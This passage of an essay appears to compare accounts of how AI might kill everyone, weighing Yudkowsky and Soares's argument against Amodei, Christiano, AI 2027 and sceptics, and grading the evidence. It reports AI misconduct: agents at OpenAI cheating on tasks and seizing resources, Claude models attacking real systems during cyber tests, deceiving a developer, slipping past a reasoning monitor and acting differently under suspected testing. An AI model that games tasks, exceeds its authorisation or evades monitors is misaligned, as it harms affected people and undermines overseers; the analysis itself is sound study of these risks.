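Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this requires a superintelligence or an AI with goals of its own, so the hypothesis could be true even if all six of the school's premises were false.

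Many of these harms already exist on a small scale, which is a good reason to take the hypothesis seriously. But Kasirzadeh's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent decline that leaves survivors, so a school member could accept the whole scenario and still say that it doesn't explain how everyone dies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team, points out that both accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. The assumption is a particular problem for the accumulative hypothesis, because a society with failing power grids and a broken economy might be unable to keep improving AI.

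The accounts also differ on when to act. MIRI wants to act before anyone trains a dangerous AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintended process involving many AIs. It concludes that much of the response would have to come later, in managing how society uses AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

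### People who want to kill

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe: people losing control of AI and people using it as a weapon. Amodei discusses both in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

He points out that the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one rarely occur in the same person. A virologist with a doctorate usually has a career and a lot to lose. Suppose one person in a million would like to kill as many people as possible, and one in 100,000 could make the weapon. If the two were independent, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08 in a population of eight billion. If AI gave everybody the skill, there would be 8,000. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.

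Amodei thinks the best counterargument is that most violent people might not go through with a biological attack, because they may lack the patience for months of work and could easily infect themselves. But he thinks this is flimsy protection, since such an attack needs to happen only once. His remedies are filters on AI models, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and better vaccines and air purification. Anthropic's filters account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models.

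He speaks of millions of deaths from most such attacks, far short of everyone. The exception is "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that make up all known organisms. Other organisms might be unable to digest them, so in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. Scientists are very unsure whether anyone could make them or what they would do.

The school can reply that a superintelligence, unlike a disease, could plan and keep looking for survivors. That is a good reason to think a hostile superintelligence is more likely than a disease to kill everyone, but terrorists could kill millions of people with an AI far too weak to take over the world.

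### Worried but not certain

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing in a data centre. He sees five dangers in this "country of geniuses". The first, that it might have hostile aims, is the subject of the school's argument. Terrorists might also use some of its members, or a dictator or company might use the whole country to seize power. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment, or change the world so quickly that society became unstable.

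He takes that danger seriously but thinks pessimists treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as definitive proof. He says they assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated and pick up a wide range of human-like characters from their training text. Later training mostly selects among these characters and can teach a model how to act as well as what to achieve.

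Yudkowsky replied, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that the number of goals makes no difference. He said that writers use the example of an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easy to explain, and that an AI that also valued staples, giant mechanical clocks and a hundred other things would have just as much use for matter and energy.

Yudkowsky is right that a hundred goals can lead an AI to seek power as surely as one can, but the number may affect whether people survive. If each of a hundred goals had an independent 2 per cent chance of including some concern for living people, the chance that at least one did would be 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and Christiano thinks even a very faint concern might be enough for people to survive. Yudkowsky's reply also doesn't address the claim that models learn human-like ways of acting. Mowshowitz expects those to fade as AIs become more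 capable.

Amodei also describes "doomerism" partly as the belief that doom is inevitable. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, rejected this description in an interview with Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing", he said. Stewart put the overall chance that superintelligence will kill everyone at 60 to 90 per cent, and the chance of disaster if someone built it with current techniques at probably over 90. So he doesn't think doom is inevitable, but he thinks it is much closer to inevitable if nobody stops the companies.

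Amodei assumes less in his own argument for worry. He argues that models behave strangely for many reasons, and that some of that behaviour will persist and some will be destructive. An AI might decide to exterminate people because they eat animals, or because it concludes that it is in a video game and must defeat the other players. Neither case depends on premise 4, since the AI is not seeking power as a means to something else.

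Amodei gives an example from Anthropic's training. The company told Claude not to cheat in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, decided it must be a "bad person" and began to behave badly in other ways. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help the company understand the environments. The episode supports his hope that developers can find and fix such faults, but he admits there may be a vast number of others, some of which people will notice only when it is too late.

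Mowshowitz considers this version extremely modest because it is only the claim that things could go wrong. He thinks they will go wrong unless people act wisely. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. He relies on better training, tools for inspecting models, monitoring, and laws that begin with transparency. He later added his plan to slow the companies down.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more worried than his employer's essay might suggest. In September 2026 he wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. GDN Online reports that he called the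 risk from existing models low and did not explain how AI would kill people.

Hubinger's figure is therefore an estimate without a full account behind it. Like Soares's figure of more than 50 per cent, it also has a deadline. If there is a 60 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, and other causes are left aside, a 10 per cent chance of extinction implies a chance of about 17 per cent that building it would kill everyone (0.10 / 0.60). That is much less than the school's 95 per cent, though Hubinger said "more than" 10 per cent. Critics suspected Anthropic of advertising how powerful its products were shortly before it sold shares to the public, but no company gains much by announcing that it has no plan, and Hubinger had expressed similar worries the year before.

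The forecast *AI 2027*, written in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is closest to the school's account. Its AIs have the wrong goals, hide them and cooperate with one another long before they kill anyone. But people get a clear warning near the end of 2027, when the leading company finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it. In one ending the company carries on and humanity dies, while in the other it slows down, manages to align its AI within months, and people survive.

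The first five premises therefore hold in the scenario's bad ending, but the scenario weakens the sixth, since people catch a dangerous AI and get to try again. Soares and Yudkowsky would find the good ending hard to believe because they expect alignment to take far longer than a few months. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at no more than one in three, so he has less reason to doubt it.

### People who reject the question

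The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't expect superintelligence to take control. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, however quickly models improve in the laboratory, because hospitals, banks and armies want proof that a system is reliable before depending on it. They argue that an AI that took instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They want societies to become better at absorbing accidents and attacks, and they fear that restricting AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and make everyone more vulnerable.

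This is a serious objection to stories in which AI transforms the world overnight. But it works better against a clumsy AI than against one that passes every test because it understands what the testers want. A dangerous AI also needn't wait for hospitals to adopt it. The agents that broke loose in 2026 did so inside OpenAI. AI companies have been much faster than factory owners to adopt their own invention, as METR found at Anthropic.

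Others object to talk of extinction itself. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does to people now, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that it draws attention away from biased software, mass surveillance and badly paid workers who label data. They also think it flatters AI companies by making their products seem almost all-powerful. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares MIRI's picture of AI with two others and similarly says that MIRI's fuels "profound and extreme fears". One of the alternatives begins with present oppression and then turns to what communities would like AI to do for them.

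The school can answer that whether AI will kill everyone doesn't depend on who benefits from people believing it, and that MIRI is asking governments to shut down the work the companies want to sell. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published some evidence on the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about extinction made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. But the experiments measured opinion, not how lawmakers and funders spend their time and money.

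Gebru and Torres have a better argument about testing. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody can list the conditions under which an AI meant to do everything must work. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead. Such systems resemble the services that Drexler proposed, and the recommendation is much the same as Yudkowsky's advice not to build AGI. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious", but Kasirzadeh argues that if the accumulative hypothesis is right, the harms that worry Gebru could eventually add up to the catastrophe that worries Hinton.

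### If every AI obeyed its owner

If someone solved alignment completely, so that every AI always did what its owner meant, the school's argument would fail. A superintelligence would have whatever goals its owner gave it, so premise 3 would be false. The school says that present methods will not produce such AIs, so this hypothetical doesn't refute it, but it does show which other accounts also depend on alignment failing.

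Most of Christiano's account would also no longer apply if AIs were obedient. He presented both versions as results of failing to solve alignment, and obedient AIs would not secretly seek influence. The slow version would still apply if AIs followed only the letter of their owners' instructions, because a policing system told to reduce reported burglaries could still hide them. Hubinger's worry about aligning a superintelligence would no longer apply, nor would the ending of *AI 2027* in which everyone dies. The other ending raises a different problem, because it leaves a small committee in charge of an obedient superintelligence.

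Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even if each AI correctly follows the goals it was given. Suppose two employers would both like to keep their human staff. If both do, each earns 10. If only one automates, it earns 15 and the other earns nothing. If both automate, each earns 5. Whatever the other does, each earns more by automating, so both order their AIs to replace the staff and end up with 5 instead of 10, even though the AIs obeyed perfectly. Obedient AIs would still help somewhat, because people could ask them for an honest account of what was happening and for help negotiating a way out.

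An AI that always obeys its owner makes misuse easier because it can't refuse to help a terrorist, so a safe AI has to disobey some people. Amodei compares obedient AIs to mercenaries and worries even more about governments and companies misusing them than about terrorists. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse to shoot or deliberately ignore offenses, but obedient drones would follow every order. Mowshowitz argues that if an AI can take over the world, whoever controls it can too.

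The stories Critch and Tsimerman tell about states, companies and terrorists would therefore remain possible, as would most of the crises in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But extinction would probably be less likely than in the school's account, because most owners want to live and a dictator needs people to rule. Everyone would die only if an owner wanted that, or if a war or an economy got out of its owners' control. A lasting loss of freedom for most people is easier to imagine in such a world than everyone's death.

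The numbers in the table refer to the school's six premises.

| Account | Who or what kills | How many AIs | How fast | Warning | Premises needed | Remedy | If every AI obeys its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The school | A misaligned superintelligence | One is enough | Suddenly | Little or none | All six | Halt development | Lapses |
| Christiano, *What failure looks like* | Influence-seeking AIs, in the sudden version | Very many | Years, then a rapid cascade | Small failures, perhaps no clear one | 1 to 4, part of 5 | Solve alignment, rely less on automation | Largely lapses |
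| Critch and Tsimerman | AI, people or nobody in particular | From a few to millions | Varies | Varies | 1 to 5 for killing by AI, mainly 1 for the rest | None proposed, but people must close all five routes | Killing by people remains |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nobody, as people can no longer afford to live | Very many | Gradually | Visible but hard to act on | 1 | Measure and protect human influence | Remains |
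| Kasirzadeh | A collapse after many crises | Many | Gradually, then suddenly | Many smaller crises | None | Deal with present harms before they add up | Mostly remains |
| Misuse | Terrorists, states or companies | One is enough | Days to years | Possibly none | None | Filters, screening and vaccines | Gets worse |
| Amodei | AIs with strange aims, or the people who use them | Up to millions of copies | Within a few years | Some, from tests and monitoring | 1, weak forms of 2 and 3, part of 5 | Better training, inspection, laws and pacing | Four of five dangers remain |
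| Hubinger | An unaligned superintelligence | Not stated | Possibly within ten years | Not stated | At least 1 and 3 | A plan for aligning superintelligence | Lapses |
| *AI 2027* | Misaligned AIs working together | A few | Within a few years | Clear evidence in 2027 | 1 to 5, part of 6 | Slow down and align | Extinction lapses, concentrated power remains |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They don't expect extinction | Many ordinary tools | Decades of adoption | Plenty | They doubt 1, 5 and 6 | Make society more resilient | Little changes |
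| Gebru and Torres | They stress present harms instead | Many existing systems | Already happening | Already visible | None | Regulate companies, build AI for defined tasks | Present harms remain |

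## How the school argues, and what counts as evidence

People who disagree about how AI might kill everyone mostly know the same facts about current systems. Much of their disagreement is about how far anyone can reason from general principles to the fate of humanity, and which observations should count as evidence.

### Arguing through stories

Yudkowsky has taught through fiction since his blogging days, when he wrote dialogues, fables about aliens and a very long Harry Potter novel about scientific reasoning. He does so again in the 2025 book. Barnett and colleagues complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The forum commenter S.K., who annotated their essay line by line, thinks a few phrases could convey the argument, and calls the metaphors an unfortunate quirk that harms its reception but not its relevance.

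In one of the book's stories, an invented company called Galvanic trains its AI, Mink, to delight users so that they keep paying. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what Mink would do if it became powerful enough to get whatever it wanted. In the simplest version, Mink wants just what training rewarded, so it keeps people in whatever condition yields the most delight for the least effort, which is nothing like a good life. In another version, training has made Mink want something that only resembles a delighted user, such as an artificial conversation partner, so it has no use for people.

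The Mink story is invented, but it is enough to prove that an ordinary commercial target is compatible with several different goals, and that even the most literal of them can be terrible when a powerful machine pursues it to the extreme. It can't show how often training goes wrong, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose which versions to tell. They also assume that Mink wants as much as possible of something, that nothing else it learned in training holds it back, and that nobody can stop it. The story gives readers who doubt these assumptions no reason to accept them.

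In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier finds the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises it never fully explains. The reviewer in Reason calls it "a daisy chain of thought experiments" supporting a claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

The critics also argue by analogy. Barnett and colleagues say that people could make genetically enhanced humans safe step by step, and that Microsoft is already too strong to switch off like a tool but too weak to take over the world. They infer that AI will also pass through a long middle stage in which people can correct mistakes. These comparisons have the same weakness as Mink, since they illustrate gradual change without showing that AI will change gradually.

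### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say how AI will develop or how it would kill people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think most of the future is hard to imagine but see "one easy call": people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

Predictions of this kind can be perfectly sound. Suppose a gambler takes £100 to a roulette wheel and bets £1 at a time on red until the money has either doubled or gone. Red comes up 18 times in 37 on average. Nobody can predict the order of the wins and losses, but

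P(ruin) = 1 / (1 + (18/19)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 99.6 per cent

We can be nearly certain of the gambler's ruin only because we know the odds and the gambler makes many bets. If red came up 19 times in 37 instead, the gambler would be just as sure to double the money. In the school's argument, premises 2 to 4 correspond to the odds. Someone who is unsure which way training pushes an AI's goals should be just as unsure about the endpoint, even if the path there matters little. Kaveh disputes the same step when he denies that the smarter side is as sure to win in the physical world as it is in chess.

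People have also predicted disasters that never came. In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) mentions Malthus's warning about population, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own earlier expectation that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari concedes that "a serial doom-monger" can still be right. Y2K is a doubtful example, since programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand. The failed nanotechnology forecast is more awkward for Yudkowsky. His present forecast has no date, so it can't fail by missing a deadline, but this also makes it harder to test.

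### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett and colleagues, who run Mechanize, a company that hopes to eventually automate all valuable work, say the case for doom is unfalsifiable. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and agree it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never came up in training, often after giving them new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

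Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a company trained these systems until they sounded friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about what drives them. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning could cast doubt on any friendly behavior. They argue that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but that nobody should take the poisoning seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

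Cookies are good evidence of generosity because people know a lot about other people. If the office had spent months training a coworker of an unknown species to bring cookies whenever anyone was watching, the cookies would be much weaker evidence of the coworker's character, though they still wouldn't be a sign of poison. The school's reply therefore removes a reason for confidence, but any reason for alarm has to come from its theory of training.

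Barnett and colleagues go further and liken the method to theology. They say Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about idealised, ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, explain their concepts through allegory, and offer a stark choice between alignment and extinction. Sigal Samuel made a related charge in Vox, that the doomers are selling a worldview more than making an argument. Someone with such a worldview can see both polite and rude chatbots as support for it, by treating the politeness as a mask and the rudeness as a glimpse of what it hides.

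The school's defenders reply that direct evidence of extinction would come too late to be useful. They also think an argument from known facts to a future danger can be sound without an experiment. An engineer can condemn a bridge from calculations before it falls. But people trust the engineer because the same theory has predicted how other bridges behave, and Barnett and colleagues are asking for a similar record of successful predictions. The school can't answer them just by saying that nobody can observe an extinction in advance.

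The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers six kinds of AI misbehaviour as evidence, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, flattering users, encouraging delusions, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think the list shows the opposite, since blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are distinctly human. S.K. answers that some models have a fixation on spirals, a drive that people struggle to explain, and that even human drives would not be reassuring, because humans have committed genocide.

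S.K.'s second point may be true, but accepting it means giving up the theory that the list was meant to support. An argument that human-like motives are dangerous is different from the school's. Better evidence of alien drives would be a model that, without any prompting, kept pursuing something no person would want, even when this made it fail its assigned task.

The school's forecasting record doesn't settle the matter either. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or expect such capable systems to be so easy to make friendly. Aaronson, by contrast, thinks he should at least move towards their view because they saw further ahead than he did. Both could be right, because someone can foresee a technology's importance and still misjudge how it will work.

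People who fear extinction can make their forecasts easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numerical predictions in their own scenario. They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, and raised the estimate to about 75 per cent in July. This is a fair test of how fast AI improves, but it gives little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone, which the scenario puts several years later.

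### What would change their minds

Several of the people in this dispute have named evidence that would move them, or have come close to it:

- Barnett and colleagues ask for research showing that present methods give AIs fundamentally alien motives, or for specific evidence that AIs are hiding hostile ones. Their trust in trial and error would also collapse if AI went almost instantly from weak to unstoppable.
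- Yudkowsky became slightly more hopeful when the experiments on emergent misalignment suggested that training links many kinds of good behaviour.
- MIRI's researchers would end a halt once scientists agreed that people could build superintelligence without destroying themselves.
- Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build powerful AI safely.
- In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, worried and unworried forecasters looked for questions whose answers would shift them most. One of the best was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

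The entries for the school are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky mainly hoped that people could use somewhat stronger AIs before one turned on them, and MIRI's condition is a scientific consensus rather than a particular result. Neither is an experiment on today's models that could lower Soares's estimate from 95 per cent to 50. The critics are right that this is a serious gap, but people can still test parts of the argument, such as whether AI improves its own research, whether agents persist at long tasks, and whether training instils what developers intended.

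### The agents of 2026

In September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed the book's first year with Duncan Sabien, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They begin with programmers handing hours of work to AI agents in 2025. They write that by March 2026 Anthropic had discovered by accident that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and that in April it launched Project Glasswing to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

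Then agents broke loose inside OpenAI. The review uses Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell over the summer. Large groups of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks, obtained resources and internet access, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. In August, outsiders learned that the events were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

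This is a list of alarming events rather than a scored set of predictions, and parts of it also support the critics. The agents were trained on human writing, and they behaved in a recognisably human way when they chose leaders and discussed death. But they also gathered resources to complete a task, as instrumental convergence would lead people to expect.

Anthropic has described its own incidents in more detail. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Each time, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had left a connection open by mistake. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, blames the set-up rather than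 a decision by the model to break out. On this reading, the model acted on false information that the tests had given it.

Anthropic had said much the same in July, when it called the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the incidents and altered the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

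The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and it was much less likely to continue when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They tended to interpret evidence so as to justify continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

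Those findings cover only the four cases. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one instance it deceived a real software developer.

### Which premises the incidents support

The incidents are good evidence that companies can train machines to pursue a goal persistently, which is half of premise 2. The runs in Anthropic's four cases each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models looked for other routes when one failed. The incidents also support the weakest form of premise 4, since the models tried to obtain money and access that nobody had offered them in order to complete the exercise. They don't show that a model would want to control the world.

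It is less clear how the four cases bear on premise 3. The school can call them failures of alignment, because the models plainly gave harm less weight than their makers intended. But the models were pursuing the goal they had been given, and none of them showed anything like Mink's taste for artificial company. People also find excuses to finish a job, so Barnett and colleagues could count the cases in favour of their own theory. The cases fit an AI with a strange goal of its own less well than one that cares too little about side effects, which could still kill people if it were powerful enough.

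They provide almost no evidence about premise 5. The models got into some outside systems, but Anthropic's tests suggest that its newer monitoring would have blocked them. Breaking into a company's database also takes far less capability than defeating humanity.

Both sides can find support for their view of premise 6. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. One of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This is an early example of a fault that escapes the checks meant to find it. But people did find the fault and could reproduce it. In one replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30 per cent of the time.

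That improvement may be partly an illusion. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they knew they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5.

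Suppose auditors find misconduct in 2 per cent of transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly in the 43 per cent where it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. All the misconduct then comes from the other 57 per cent, where the rate is 2/0.57, or about 3.5 per cent. A distortion of that size would be tolerable, but the model may be suspicious mainly in the audits where misconduct would matter most, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

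Yudkowsky himself supplied a good rule for using such evidence, in a 2007 essay called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If seeing something would make a person more confident, then not seeing it must make that person less confident:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H, given E) + P(not E) × P(H, given not E)

Suppose someone thinks the school has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that a year with incidents like those of 2026 is 80 per cent likely if the school is right and 40 per cent likely if it is wrong. The incidents raise that 50 per cent to 67 per cent, and a quiet year would have lowered it to 25 per cent. So a Yudkowskian who now cites the incidents should have been prepared to become less worried if they had not happened, and a critic who would have cited a quiet year should now be more worried.

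### Who believes what

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with results published in 2023. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, with rewards for persuading others. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged over months of argument.

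The institute then asked 22 people with opposing views to work out why they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Neither side changed its estimate much. The participants expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point by 2030.

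The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics seem to have expected the worst harm to come much later than the worried group did.

Their record on the speed of AI therefore matters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

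Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were badly wrong too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median answer was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and Claude and Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

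These errors weaken the superforecasters' authority on premise 1, but correcting them does not produce the school's answer. Suppose the median superforecaster had given superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. An extinction risk of 0.38 per cent then implies a risk of 0.76 per cent if it does arrive. Raising the chance of arrival to 95 per cent takes the overall risk only to about 0.7 per cent. The 0.76 per cent ought to rise somewhat too, because a faster arrival would leave less time to solve alignment. But to get anywhere near Soares's figure, the superforecaster must also have been badly wrong about alignment or about what a misaligned AI would do, and forecasts of revenue and test scores don't test either judgement.

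Many experts have not considered the school's argument in detail. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, though 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were the least familiar with the safety concepts in the survey.

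The survey can't show that experts would worry more if they read more, because people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject than those who find it implausible. Reading more may still make some experts worry more, as it did Gowers. The 21 per cent is also imprecise, because there were only 111 respondents. Even if they were a random sample of the field, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 13 to 29 per cent.

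*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. It describes a community, shaped by effective altruism and work on existential risk, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer may learn the arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accept them, and then do research that the same community judges. Agreement among such people is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the conclusion independently.

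Commenters on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues applied a cruder version of this test to both sides. One distrusted the essay because Mechanize makes its money from automation. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they declared the risk low. A third thought those salaries were modest for the AI industry and said Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded.
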